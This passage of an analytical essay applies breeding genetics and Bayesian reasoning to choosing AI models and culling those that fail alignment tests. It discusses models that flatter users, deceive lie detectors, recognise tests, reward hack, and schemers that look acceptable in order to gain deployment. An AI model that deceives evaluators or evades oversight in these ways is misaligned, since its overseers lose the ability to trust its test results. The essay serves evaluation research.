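A particular candidate wins with score x if it scores x, which has density φ(x), and the other n − 1 candidates all score less, which has probability Φ(x)^(n−1). Any of the n candidates could win, so we multiply by n, and the integral averages x over all possible winning scores. For 20 candidates, the average winning score is 1.87. This is slightly below the 2.06 that breeders use for the best twentieth of a large population, because a set of only 20 sometimes contains no outstanding candidate. Multiplying 1.87 by 0.4 gives the shift of 0.75.

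If the team had deliberately picked the most flattering of the 20, the shift would have been 1.87. Picking by coding score produced 40 percent of that, which equals the correlation between the two traits. *Genetic Evaluation Weight, Carcass and Stayability in Nellore Females* calculates a similar ratio for cattle, comparing the gain in one trait from selecting on another with the gain from selecting on the first trait directly. In Darwin's terms, the correlation measures how effective unconscious selection for a trait is compared with methodical selection for it.

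Culling has a weaker effect. Suppose the team discards every candidate that scores below the recipe's average and releases a random survivor. The survivors' scores average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, so flattery shifts by 0.32. Discarding the ten lowest-scoring of the 20 candidates instead shifts it by 0.31.

These are averages over many such choices, and any one choice can differ. The top scorer's flattery has a standard deviation of about 0.94, only slightly less than a random candidate's. In roughly one case in five, the top scorer flatters users less than the average candidate does.

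A modest shift in the average can make extreme cases much more common. If a model counts as seriously sycophantic when its flattery is at least two standard deviations above average, about 2.3 percent of candidates qualify. The share rises to about 9 percent among models chosen as the top scorer out of 20, and to about 4 percent among models picked at random from those that survive the cull.

Lencz, Backenroth and colleagues (2021) studied the same kind of choice in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*. Some couples who use in vitro fertilisation screen their embryos with a polygenic risk score, which estimates disease risk by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. The researchers calculated how much two ways of choosing among five embryos would reduce that risk. Excluding only embryos in the riskiest 2 percent, then implanting any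 other, lowered the risk by less than 10 percent with scores as accurate as today's. Implanting the embryo with the lowest score could lower it by about half for diseases that affect at most 5 percent of people. Excluding only the riskiest embryos did little because most people who develop a disease don't have extreme scores.

Lencz and colleagues also simulated a second disease that tends to be less likely when the first is more likely. With a genetic correlation of −0.3, the strongest negative correlation in the database they consulted, choosing against a disease that affects 1 person in 100 made the other disease 22 percent more likely. With a more typical correlation of −0.1, the increase was about 6 percent. These results come from a statistical model and simulated couples, since nobody has followed children chosen this way into old age.

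### When the assumptions fail

The figure of 1.87 is based on the assumptions that the candidates are independent and that score and flattery are jointly normal, meaning that each trait has a bell-shaped distribution and so does any weighted sum of the two. The straight-line relation follows from joint normality.

Real scores can be far from normally distributed. Of the eight runs in *Through the Looking Glass*, five ended with almost the same perplexity and three failed. The failures account for nearly all of the spread, so the best run was only about half a standard deviation better than the average, compared with the 1.42 expected for the best of eight under a normal distribution. With runs like these, picking the best does little more than avoid the failures. The effect would also be smaller on a benchmark where scores spread evenly between a floor and a ceiling. The best of 20 would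 then be 1.57 standard deviations above the average, and flattery would shift by 0.63.

Checkpoints saved from one run are not independent, because each grew out of the one before. Suppose any two of them have a correlation of 0.9 on each trait, measured relative to checkpoints from other runs. The spread within the run is then only about a third of the spread between runs. If score and flattery still have a correlation of 0.4 inside the run, picking the best of 20 checkpoints shifts flattery by 0.24 instead of 0.75. Embryos from one couple are also correlated, though less strongly, because siblings share much of their inheritance. Lencz and colleagues therefore give the embryos' scores half the variance found in the population.

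### Five generations of models

Suppose the team builds a second set of 20 candidates from the first winner, picks the best coder again, and continues for five generations. Each winner's flattery depends on how much of the accumulated shift each new set inherits. The table gives its expected value, in standard deviations above the original recipe's average.

| Share of the shift inherited | Winner 1 | Winner 2 | Winner 3 | Winner 4 | Winner 5 |
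|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half | 0.75 | 1.12 | 1.31 | 1.40 | 1.45 |
| All | 0.75 | 1.49 | 2.24 | 2.99 | 3.73 |

With full inheritance, as when a developer continues from the winner's weights and further training doesn't affect flattery, each choice adds another 0.75. The fifth winner can be expected to flatter users more than all but about one in 10,000 of the original candidates. With half inheritance, each round of new training removes half of what earlier choices built up. The fifth winner then reaches 1.45, which about one in 14 of the original candidates would match, and the average can never exceed 1.49, however many generations follow. A team that reuses only its recipe stays at 0.75.

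Half inheritance erodes the gains from selection more in models than a heritability of one half does in sheep. Lambs don't inherit the part of their parents' advantage that came from pasture and luck, but the flock loses that part only once and keeps the genetic gains of earlier generations. In models, each new round of training can change the dispositions inherited from earlier ones.

The table is also based on the assumption that every new set of 20 varies as much as the first and has the same correlation. In animal breeding, a trait often stops responding to selection after many generations, in some cases because the useful genetic variation has run out. New seeds and new data can renew the variation among models, but flattery can't increase further once a model always agrees with the user.

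### The founder effect

Biologists often illustrate the founder effect with islands. If a few birds settle on an empty island, their descendants will all carry whatever traits those birds happened to have, such as an unusual feather colour that did nothing to help them get there.

A model release resembles this, with a single founder. Suppose the 20 candidates also differ in how often they use semicolons, and that this is unrelated to coding. The expected shift in semicolon use is zero, but the winner's rate will on average be 0.8 standard deviations away from the mean, in one direction or the other. Once the team releases that candidate, all its users get that same rate.

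That accidental deviation of 0.8 is slightly larger than the 0.75 that the correlation with coding adds to flattery. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the size of an oddity in a released model about whether selection produced it. A model also has many traits. If 100 of them are independent of one another and of the score, we should expect four or five to be more than two standard deviations from the average. Users would notice these, and might think the developer's tests had favoured those traits.

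Accidental changes can also accumulate in a lineage, though more slowly than correlated responses. When each generation inherits everything, a trait unrelated to the score takes a random step each time, equally likely to be up or down. After five generations, such a trait has a standard deviation of 2.2 around its starting point, while flattery has moved by an expected 3.7 in one direction. After 20 generations, the figures would be 4.5 and 15, because accidental drift grows with the square root of the number of generations, while a correlated response grows in proportion to that number. In a lineage that passes on only the recipe, each release has a new founder, so the previous release's accidental changes disappear.

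### Repeating the choice on fresh candidates

To find out whether selection or accident made a released model flatter its users, the team can train new sets of 20 candidates from the same recipe with new seeds, pick the one with the highest coding score from each set, and measure how much the winners flatter. If the first winner's flattery was an accident, the new winners' flattery will scatter evenly around that of the average candidate. If choosing by coding score favours flattery, the winners' average will be near 0.75. The team needs new sets because the same candidate would win again from the original 20.

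One repetition is weak evidence because each winner's flattery varies by about 0.94. The average of 12 winners has a standard error (typical chance variation) of about 0.27, so a true shift of 0.75 would usually be distinguishable from zero. This requires 240 training runs and a good estimate of how much the average candidate flatters. Darwin's two Leicester flocks amounted to only two repetitions, and each owner had his own idea of a good sheep, which is partly why we can't tell from them what made the flocks diverge.

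Another method needs fewer candidates, but the team must have kept the ones it rejected. If it measures flattery in all of them, it can calculate the correlation directly. It would need about 47 candidates to detect a correlation of 0.4 as reliably as it would detect the shift with 12 winners. The original 20 are too few, because a correlation of 0.4 among 20 candidates falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This method relies on the straight-line relation, whereas repeating the choice tests the winners themselves.

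A developer can't train dozens of full-size models to answer this question, so it would have to use small ones. It would also have to assume that score and flattery are related in large models as they are in small ones.

### Limits on the effect

Training more candidates increases the shift, but not by much. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a short formula for the expected maximum that is accurate for anything from two to 100 million draws:

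m(n) ≈ (0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

The shift in flattery grows slowly as the number of candidates increases. Doubling the candidates from 20 to 40 would raise it only from 0.75 to 0.86.

| Candidates | Expected best score | Shift in flattery (correlation 0.4) | Most information the choice can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 1 bit |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.47 | 2.3 bits |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 4.3 bits |
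| 100 | 2.51 | 1.00 | 6.6 bits |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.30 | 10 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 1.95 | 19.9 bits |

The last column is in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Naming one of 20 candidates takes at most 4.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 20, so a single choice can't carry more information than that about what the developer wants, however elaborate the evaluation. This also limits how much a choice can favor rare dispositions. If one candidate in a million from some recipe would sabotage its users' code, the chance that a set of 20 includes one is at most 20 in a million, and no selection criterion can raise the chance of releasing one above that. Culling at the average can at most double the chance, because half of all candidates survive. A disposition that training almost never produces will therefore almost never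 reach users through a single choice of this kind, although a lineage could build it up in small steps.

Noise in the score weakens the shift further. A benchmark with few problems partly measures luck. Suppose the correlation of 0.4 is between flattery and real coding ability, and luck supplies half of the variance in scores. The correlation between flattery and the score is then only 0.28, and choosing the best of 20 shifts flattery by 0.53. The winner's expected advantage also falls from 1.87 to 0.93 on a new set of problems. This is the breeder's equation again, with the reliability of the test in place of heritability. Noise doesn't reduce the founder effect, however. Luck plays a larger part in choosing the winner, but the winner's unrelated traits are as far from average as before, and everybody still gets them.

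When flattery correlates with the score, adding candidates raises the top scorer's expected flattery but makes it less likely to be the most flattering candidate. People sometimes confuse these two claims. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains why the best candidate on one trait is rarely the best on another, even when the two traits are closely related. In its simulations, the correlation had to be about 0.85 for the top scorer among 20 to have an even chance of also being highest on a second trait. This happens even when the traits are normally distributed, so it doesn't contradict the formula.

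More seriously, the correlation may be different among the highest scorers. Ordinary candidates might score well by understanding the problems, while the highest scores come from writing code that merely suits the tests. The winners would then have whatever traits go with writing such code, and the 0.4 correlation measured across the whole set would predict those traits poorly. This makes extrapolating from 20 candidates to a million especially risky.

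Correlations can also depend on which candidates we compare. *Gattaca as a lens on contemporary genetics* points out that a genetic score used in embryo selection may predict a trait less well among siblings than in the general population, and even less well if the environment changes. Runs of one recipe are like siblings. Coding ability and flattery may be correlated across models from different companies only because the companies with the best coding data also reward agreement. That correlation need not hold among 20 runs that differ only in their seeds.

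Training influences a model far more than the final choice does. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* took in 15.1 trillion tokens in its main run. If it kept only one bit from every million tokens, it would have absorbed about 15 million bits, compared with 22 from five successive choices among 20 models. Training also sets the average and spread of the models to choose from. A model guessing at random among 50,000 word fragments would have a loss of about 10.8. The sibling models that broke on different jailbreaks ended at about 2.66, and late in training a rerun stayed within about 0.01 of their average, so choosing among siblings like these could hardly change the loss.

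The candidates' dispositions may vary more than their losses, as the different jailbreaks suggest, and a few bits of selection can matter a great deal if they determine whether the model flatters. But when a disposition appears in every candidate, choosing among them can't have produced it. It must have come from the data, the rewards or an earlier model in the lineage. OpenAI's goblins, for example, came from rewards in training.

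### Selection indices

Animal breeders usually deal with correlated responses by choosing with a selection index, a single number that combines several traits. *Quantitative genetic analysis reveals potential to breed for improved white clover growth* uses the standard version, the Smith–Hazel index:

b = P⁻¹Aw

w lists how much a unit of each trait is worth to the breeder. P is a table of the measured traits' variances and covariances (how they vary together), and A is the same table for the inherited part alone. Multiplying by P⁻¹, the inverse of P, undoes the overlap between traits that vary together. The result, b, lists the weight each measurement should get. A trait the breeder values highly can still get a low weight if its measurements reveal little about what offspring will inherit.

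When a team chooses once among models it has measured exactly, A and P are the same and the weights are the values in w. The team with 20 candidates could subtract some multiple of each candidate's flattery from its coding score and release the one with the highest total.

| What the team picks by | Expected coding score of the winner | Expected flattery of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Coding score alone | +1.87 | +0.75 |
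| Coding score minus 0.4 × flattery | +1.71 | 0 |
| Coding score minus flattery | +1.02 | −1.02 |

The middle row holds flattery constant by using what breeders call a restricted index. Subtracting 0.4 times the flattery score from the coding score leaves only the part of the coding score that is unrelated to flattery. This reduces the team's expected gain in coding by just 8 percent. If the correlation were 0.8, the reduction would be 40 percent, because few candidates would then code unusually well without flattering.

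Whether the bottom row is better than the middle one depends on what the team values. In the model of fish breeding, when the breeding goal included feed conversion as well as growth, the outcome depended on the combination of the traits' weights, variances and correlations. Feed conversion improved by similar amounts whether the researchers weighted the traits by economic or environmental value.

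An index can include only traits that somebody has measured. To find the multiplier of 0.4, the team must measure flattery in enough candidates to estimate the correlation. It must also measure flattery in each of the 20 candidates it is choosing among, because knowing from an earlier project that good coders tend to flatter doesn't reveal which of the current good coders are exceptions. A trait that nobody has thought of gets no weight, and it keeps shifting with the score.

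A poor measurement gives only partial protection. Suppose the team's test of flattery is half noise, and the team subtracts just enough of the test result to leave the index unrelated to it. On average, the winner will then have a normal test result, but its real flattery will still be about 0.39 standard deviations above the mean, roughly half the original shift. If the team knew how noisy the test was, it could correct for this by giving the test more weight. But the team would then also be selecting for anything that lowers a candidate's test result, including habits that don't reduce flattery elsewhere.

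## What follows from discarding runs that fail an alignment test

A selection index requires the team to measure each trait in every candidate and decide how much it matters. A simpler remedy is to set a standard and discard whatever falls below it, as nurserymen did with rogues. An alignment test is an evaluation meant to distinguish models with acceptable dispositions (aligned models) from models without them (misaligned models). The team trains a model and tests it. If the model fails, the team discards it and tries another training idea, repeating this until a model passes.

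Suppose that 10 percent of the team's ideas would produce an aligned model, and that the test is right 90 percent of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. If the team tried 100 ideas, ten would produce aligned models, and nine of those would pass. The other 90 would produce misaligned models, and nine of those would also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, compared with 10 percent for an untested one.

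Bayes' rule gives the same answer in one line:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. In this example it is nine, and multiplying odds of 10 to 90 by nine gives 90 to 90, or even odds.

This example comes from a March 2025 debate about whether developers should train models on alignment tests or use the tests only to check finished models. Those who favour only checking finished models accept that the real figures could be far worse. If only 1 percent of ideas work and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, passing raises the odds of alignment from 1:99 to 2:99, so a model that passes has about a 2 percent chance of being aligned. Both cases come from the debate, and the calculations below extend them with invented numbers.

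Several weak tests could together provide as much evidence as a strong one if their errors are independent. Suppose each of six tests passes 80 percent of aligned models and 40 percent of misaligned ones. An aligned model is then 64 times as likely as a misaligned one to pass all six, so passing them raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1 percent to 39 percent. But only about one model in 150 would pass all six, so a team would need about 150 runs on average to get one, compared with between five and six in the first example. Few developers could afford 150 full-size runs.

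### Training on the test

The team could avoid discarding those runs by using the test during training and adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model fails. Suppose a small change to the weights can turn a misaligned model that fails the test into a misaligned model that passes. Training will then probably make that change, since it is the shortest way to remove the penalty. Nearly every model will pass, and the probability that a passing model is aligned may stay near 10 percent. This prediction is a plausible guess about what gradient descent does, whereas the 50 percent figure follows from the assumptions by arithmetic.

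A farmer buying a sheepdog faces a similar problem. If he asks each dog to pen three sheep, most of the dogs that manage it will be good with sheep. But if the sellers hear about the test and drill every dog on the same three sheep in the same yard, nearly all the dogs will pass, and the test won't help him choose.

Whether training on such a test works depends on the details, as Cundy and Gleave (2025) found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, though some who favour checking finished models call it doomed. They built a detector that checks a model's internal activity for signs of lying, and used it to help label about 65,000 pairs of answers, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. Their simulated labellers usually preferred the lie if the detector missed it, and rarely did if the detector caught it. They then trained models on these preferences,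 which rewarded lying undetected the most.

When the training method let models try out their own answers, some learned to do this and deceived more than 85 percent of the time. The same method produced honest models when the detector caught enough of the lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. A second method, which trains models only on ready-made pairs of answers, kept deception below 25 percent at realistic levels of detection. The starting models had already learned to be mostly honest, and the preceding text plainly contradicted the lies, so a test for subtler dispositions might fare worse. Still, "doomed" is too strong, at least when the detector is good and training is limited.

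Critics of the original argument also reply that training and validation are not cleanly separate. Very little of what a developer trains on is wholly unrelated to alignment. The training texts contain many examples of people being honest, and the rewards favour answers that look helpful to a judge. Both are imperfect proxies for the dispositions the developer wants. If a test saved for the end overlaps with proxies already used in training, it is less informative than it seems. *PragReST* is an extreme case, because the same rule supplied both the reward and the score for choosing a checkpoint.

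On this reply, Bayes' rule still holds, but the way the team trains affects both of its terms. Using a proxy in training may weaken the test while making more of the models aligned to begin with. Suppose it cuts the likelihood ratio from nine to two but raises the share of aligned models from 10 to 40 percent. A model that passes then has a 57 percent chance of being aligned (odds of 40 to 60, times two), compared with 50 percent if the team had held the test back. If the share rises only to 20 percent, the chance is 33 percent, and the team should have held the test back. Which of these happens depends on what the proxy does throughout training, perhaps most of all early on, when a model may be too weak to circumvent anything, so knowing that a test is easy to circumvent isn't enough to predict the result.

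Training on a proxy can also make a test counterproductive. A test that counts the mistakes a model admits to might fail a mostly sound model that reports its errors and pass a worse one that conceals them. Retraining until a model passed would then do more harm than keeping the model that failed.

Those who favour checking finished models concede that their arithmetic describes a team that draws ideas blindly and keeps the first model to pass. Real developers use the scores of earlier attempts to choose what to try next, and they usually want the highest score they can get. The test then influences training through their decisions, even though the loss contains no penalty. This influence is weaker when developers work out why a model failed and fix the cause than when they try one change after another until the failures stop.

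In ordinary machine learning, developers routinely choose models by validation scores, and it is somewhat reassuring that they overfit to those scores much less than models overfit to their training data. But *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how selection shapes what AI systems pursue, warns that developers who repeatedly see bad results may end up training on material similar to their own tests. This could teach a model to behave well in evaluations specifically. Models may also recognise tests, in which case passing is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

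### When ideas succeed or fail together

In the first example, each idea has an independent 10 percent chance of success. Real training ideas come from people who read one another's work, use similar data and build similar models. If one idea fails because of something all the ideas share, the others will probably fail too.

Suppose the team thinks it equally likely that 20 percent of its ideas work and that none do. The average is still 10 percent. If 20 percent work, 26 in every 100 runs pass, of which 18 are aligned and 8 are misaligned, so a passing model has an 18/26, or 69 percent, chance of being aligned. If none work, 10 in every 100 runs pass and all of them are misaligned. The probability that a passing model is aligned is 69 percent of the probability the team assigns to some of its ideas working, which depends on what the team has seen.

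- **The team trains one model and it passes.** A pass is 2.6 times likelier if some ideas work (26 percent against 10), so the probability that some do rises from 50 to 72 percent. Multiplying 72 percent by 69 percent gives 50 percent, exactly as in the first example.
- **The team retrains until a model passes, and we hear only that one did.** Some model would have passed sooner or later in either case, so this news doesn't change the probability that some ideas work. It stays at 50 percent, and the passing model is aligned with probability 35 percent.
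- **The team discards exactly ten models and the eleventh passes.** The probability of this sequence is 0.74¹⁰ × 0.26, or 0.0128, if some ideas work, and 0.9¹⁰ × 0.1, or 0.0349, if none do. The probability that some ideas work falls to 27 percent, and the passing model is aligned with probability 19 percent.

| Models discarded before the first pass | Chance the passing model is aligned, if each idea independently has a 10% chance | The same, if either 20% of ideas work or none do |
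|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 47% |
| 5 | 50% | 34% |
| 10 | 50% | 19% |
| 20 | 50% | 3% |
| Number unknown | 50% | 35% |

The number of discarded runs is evidence about the model that passed. Earlier failures make it more likely that none of the team's ideas work and that this model passed by mistake, even though they didn't change its weights or its test result. Anyone judging a released model would want to know how many others the developer discarded.

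The number of failed runs matters more when the ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that every idea works and a 90 percent chance that none does. If the first model passes, it has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If the first fails and the second passes, the two results cancel out and the probability is back at 10 percent. After two failures and a pass, it is about 1 percent. A team that retrained until a model passed, without counting the failures, would gain nothing from the test.

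The strength of the evidence also depends on which runs failed. If ten runs that differed only in their seeds all failed, that is strong evidence against their recipe, so the team should worry if an eleventh passes. It is weaker evidence against a quite different recipe. A team can use this by testing ideas on trial models that need little compute and dropping the bad ones, which works better than drawing again at random from the same list of ideas. But using earlier scores this way also blurs the line between validation and training, so the team's ideas improve while its test becomes somewhat less reliable.

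### What the cull lets through

So far, every misaligned model has had a 10 percent chance of passing, but in practice some would be easier to catch than others. Suppose 80 of the 90 misaligned models are open, meaning that the test readily brings out their misbehaviour, and only 1.25 percent of them pass. The other ten are quiet, meaning that the test rarely brings out their misbehaviour, and 80 percent of them pass.

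| Kind of model | Before the test | Chance of passing | After the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Misaligned and open | 80 | 1.25% | 1 |
| Misaligned and quiet | 10 | 80% | 8 |

Nine of the 90 misaligned models pass, as before, so a passing model still has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. But quiet models rise from 11 percent of the misaligned models before the test to 89 percent of those that pass. Their share of all models rises from 10 to 44 percent. This is close to the largest increase possible, because when 18 percent of candidates pass, no disposition can become more than 5.6 times as common.

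The team selected methodically for alignment. Nobody wanted quiet models, and unless somebody had done this calculation, nobody expected them, so the team selected them unconsciously. Flattery just happened to accompany a high coding score, but quietness helps a misaligned model pass, so in Sober's terms there was selection for it. The team should therefore fix the criterion by finding a test that catches quiet models.

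Darwin's remark that breeders can select only visible traits applies here too. In the *Origin* he notes that the owner of a white flock must kill any lamb that shows even a little black. In most white breeds black wool is recessive, which Darwin did not know, so a lamb is black only if it inherits the variant from both parents. If one lamb in 100 is black in a flock that mates at random, about 18 of the white ones carry a single copy. Killing the black lamb makes the flock look white, but it removes only 2 of the 20 copies and leaves the other 18 in the white lambs.

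Repeating the same kind of test helps much less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose the team gives its 18 survivors a second test that is also right 90 percent of the time. If the second test catches quiet and open models equally well, a model that passes both tests is aligned with probability 90 percent. If it has the same blind spot as the first, about eight aligned models and six quiet ones pass again, and the probability is only 56 percent. Likewise, the six weak tests that together raised the probability from 1 percent to 39 percent would raise it by less if they all missed the same models.

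Discarding runs that fail an alignment test does not make any model better aligned. The next set of models will have the same proportions of passing and failing models unless the team starts from the weights of a model that passed.

Quiet models might be rare, which might leave the test little to favour, but the essay on behavioral selection gives a reason to expect some. It argues that when developers check models before release, they ideally favour the motivations they intended. But if they can't reliably identify schemers, which are models that seek deployment as a means to other aims, checking may also favour competent schemers, because a schemer that fails inspection loses its chance of deployment and so has a reason to look acceptable. A schemer could still fail because it lacks skill or because developers can see enough of its workings. The argument is about AI systems more capable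 than most that researchers have studied, and the essay doesn't estimate how common schemers would be.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a way to check whether selection is responsible in a given case. Its theoretical result is that the effect of selecting on a score depends on how the probability of misalignment changes as the score rises. In its experiments, that probability mostly varied by less than 10 percentage points, and training without any selection changed the models' alignment at least as much as training with it. The researchers attribute most of the change to the way their method relabelled the training data. In one exception, involving reward hacking (getting a high reward without doing the task as intended), the probability did vary with the score, and the theory predicted the effect correctly. In the invented example, the relation is very steep,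 because 99 percent of the models that fail the test are misaligned, compared with 50 percent of those that pass. To find out whether its own test works like that, a developer would have to study the models that fail as well as those that pass, ideally with a method other than the test.

### Conditions the test leaves out

A candidate can also pass a test that is accurate for every situation it includes and still fail in other situations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), using programs that decide whether an AI agent may take an action. The programs started out correct. Language models then edited them repeatedly, mostly to make them more efficient or clearer, and an edited version could replace the current one only if it passed a full set of tests.

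One way to save money was to store the result of a permission check and check again only when the user's access token changed. This passed every test. After four rounds of editing, the researchers introduced a new condition, in which somebody further up the chain could withdraw permission without changing the token. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 now took unauthorised actions, while the original programs, which checked every time, stayed correct. The outcome depended on which model did the editing. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to fail by leaving permitted work undone, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder had no trouble.

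These were short programs with known rules, and selection was not the only cause, since the editing model wrote the shortcuts. The cull worked as designed but did not protect against a shortcut that was harmless under every condition it tested. Language model developers face the same difficulty and know far less about the conditions their model will meet.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues examined the effect of relying on old test results. In 22 of 48 editing histories, the system kept an unsafe program because it had scored highly before the change, even though the same archive contained a correct one. Choosing by fresh tests removed all the failures that those tests could detect, but 6 of the 48 chosen programs still proved unsafe on separate tests not used for selection.

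They also examined 14 cases in which the program in use and both of its proposed replacements failed. In all 14, a rule that kept the current program unless something better passed left the unsafe program running, while a rule that went back to the original program restored safety. A developer who discards every new model that fails but keeps the old one in service is following the first rule, and the old model may never have faced the new test.

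## What breeding experiments show about unselected traits

The calculations above used invented correlations between coding scores and flattery. Animal breeders have real data, because they have selected for one trait over many generations and recorded what else changed. The best-known case is a fox-breeding experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in Novosibirsk, Siberia, in 1959. Lyudmila Trut, who joined him as a student, continued it after his death.

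Belyaev wanted to explain a pattern that Darwin had noticed. Domestic animals of many species have floppy ears, curly tails, white patches and long breeding seasons, which their wild relatives mostly lack. Researchers now call these traits the domestication syndrome. Belyaev suspected that early farmers had kept the animals that were least afraid of people, and that the other traits had followed without farmers needing to select for them. To test this, he selected foxes only for tameness.

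### Breeding for tameness

Belyaev started with 30 male foxes and 100 vixens, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes how the researchers selected among the foxes' descendants. Once a month, starting when a pup was one month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, each fox got a final grade. Class III foxes fled or bit, Class II foxes put up with handling, and Class I foxes wagged their tails and whined. In the sixth generation, some pups were so eager for human contact that the researchers added a higher class, the "domesticated elite". Typically only 4 or 5 percent of males and about 20 percent of females were allowed to breed. The researchers did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that any tameness would be inherited and not learned.

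| Generation | Share of foxes in the elite class |
|---|---|
| 6 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 35% |
| 30 to 35 (in 1999) | 70–80% |
| 58 (in 2017) | about 70% |

The first and last figures come from *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, which Trut wrote with the biologist Lee Alan Dugatkin in 2017.

Trut's group estimated that genes account for about 35 percent of the variation in how foxes react defensively to an experimenter. According to the breeder's equation, selection this strict should then raise average tameness by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. If tameness has a bell-shaped distribution and the elite are all the foxes above a fixed level of tameness, the table implies that the average rose by only about 0.3 standard deviations per generation between the sixth and the tenth, and by less than 0.1 after that. The researchers crossed their foxes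 with animals from commercial farms to limit inbreeding, which would have slowed progress.

Two other lines of foxes help rule out better care or more generous grading as part of the reason the share of elite foxes rose. Belyaev kept an unselected line of farm foxes for comparison and, according to Scientific American's *Man's new best friend*, used a similar method to breed another line for fear and aggression. If care or grading had caused the change, the lines should not have diverged.

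Pups might also learn tameness from their mothers. To test this, Trut exchanged embryos between pregnant tame and aggressive vixens, leaving some of each mother's own embryos in place. She told the pups apart by coat colour. Tame pups born to an aggressive mother ran to the cage door wagging their tails as soon as they could walk, while her own pups growled. The pups took after their genetic mothers, although both kinds had shared a womb and a nest.

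These experiments are good evidence that tameness itself responded to selection. Even the main critics of the fox experiment accept that the tame foxes have heritable differences in social behaviour.

### What else changed in the foxes

The evidence on other traits is less consistent. White patches appeared in the eighth to tenth generations, followed by floppy ears and curled tails, and after 15 to 20 generations some foxes had short legs or misaligned jaws. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) collected the published trait frequencies for the tame and unselected lines.

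| Trait | Tame line | Unselected line |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears still floppy after three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Fewer than one tame fox in 400 had the floppy ears that feature in many retellings of the experiment, and the trait was nearly as common in the unselected line. If researchers had examined 20,000 foxes in each line, these rates would mean 46 cases in the tame line and 34 in the unselected line, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Many of the floppy ears later straightened. Trut wrote that the unusual traits were at least ten times rarer in commercial foxes, which roughly fits the figures for white patches and tails but not those for mottling or ears.

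Curled tails were much more common in the tame line, but they may not be a separate trait. Foxes let their tails hang when relaxed and raise them when excited. A fox that is excited to see the experimenter may carry its tail higher, in which case the tail is another sign of the tameness that Belyaev selected for.

After 12 generations, the tame foxes' resting level of corticosteroids, which help the body respond to stress, was slightly more than half that of a control group. After 28 to 30 generations, it was about a quarter. The tame foxes also had more serotonin, which is thought to inhibit aggression, in their brains. The breeders did not select foxes by hormone level, but a fox that finds people less stressful is more likely to approach them. These changes may be part of how selection made the foxes tame, so they are also weak examples of selection changing an unrelated trait.

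Tame foxes also reached sexual maturity about a month earlier than other foxes. About 16 percent had a longer breeding season, and a few vixens mated twice in a year, but no pup from an out-of-season mating survived to adulthood. Fur farmers had tried for decades to breed foxes that reproduced more than once a year, and Belyaev's group failed too. Trut reported that tame vixens had litters one pup larger on average, but Lord and colleagues cite other work on these foxes that found no increase in fecundity.

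Lord and colleagues suggest that the longer season follows from lower fear, because chronic stress limits breeding in captivity. An early report from Novosibirsk supports this, as less fearful foxes bred earlier and a fox that became more fearful with age no longer bred early. That fox's genes had not changed, which suggests that fear itself affects breeding. If so, selection against fear would alter the breeding season even if no gene influenced the two separately.

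White patches are therefore the best candidate for a trait that changed without being part of tameness. Belyaev traced them to a single gene, which he called Star. In an embryo with even one copy, the cells that will make pigment reach some parts of the skin about two days late, and many may die. In an earlier count, only 3.7 percent of foxes from tame lines had the pattern, but that was more than three times the rate in other foxes.

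### The Canadian founders

The founders came from fur farms, though popular accounts often describe them as wild foxes. Belyaev knew their origin but added to the confusion by calling his unselected foxes "wild controls". Lord and colleagues traced the stock further back, to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton worked out how to breed foxes in captivity in the 1880s. In 1928 Leo Frank, a promoter of the industry, supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia. Geneticists tested mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, in 24 of the Novosibirsk foxes and found that all of it was of Canadian origin.

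The Canadian farmers bred for fur, and some deliberately selected for white markings. Their foxes occasionally had floppy ears, and breeding seasons seem to have been longer than in the wild. Photographs from 1922 show foxes feeding around Frank and one lying in his arms. Lord and colleagues found no record of anyone breeding the foxes for friendliness, but experts at the time associated docility with fertility. Many wild foxes would not breed in captivity, and females often ate their young. Farmers could breed only from the foxes that reproduced in a cage, and these were probably the calmer ones. If so, the farmers were unconsciously selecting for tameness decades before Belyaev did so methodically.

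Lord and colleagues argue that a trait belongs to a domestication syndrome only if it meets three conditions. It must appear, or at least quickly become more common, when selection for tameness begins. It must be significantly more common in the selected population. And within that population, tamer individuals must be more likely to have it. They looked at foxes and seven other species and found none in which the reported traits met all three.

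The Canadian history refutes the claim that selection for tameness produced white patches from nothing, but selection could still have made them more common. Selection can act only on existing variation, so Belyaev's hypothesis requires a few white-marked foxes among the founders. At a rate of 1 percent, only one or two of his 130 founders would have had white patches, so the trait could easily have seemed new when it appeared several generations later.

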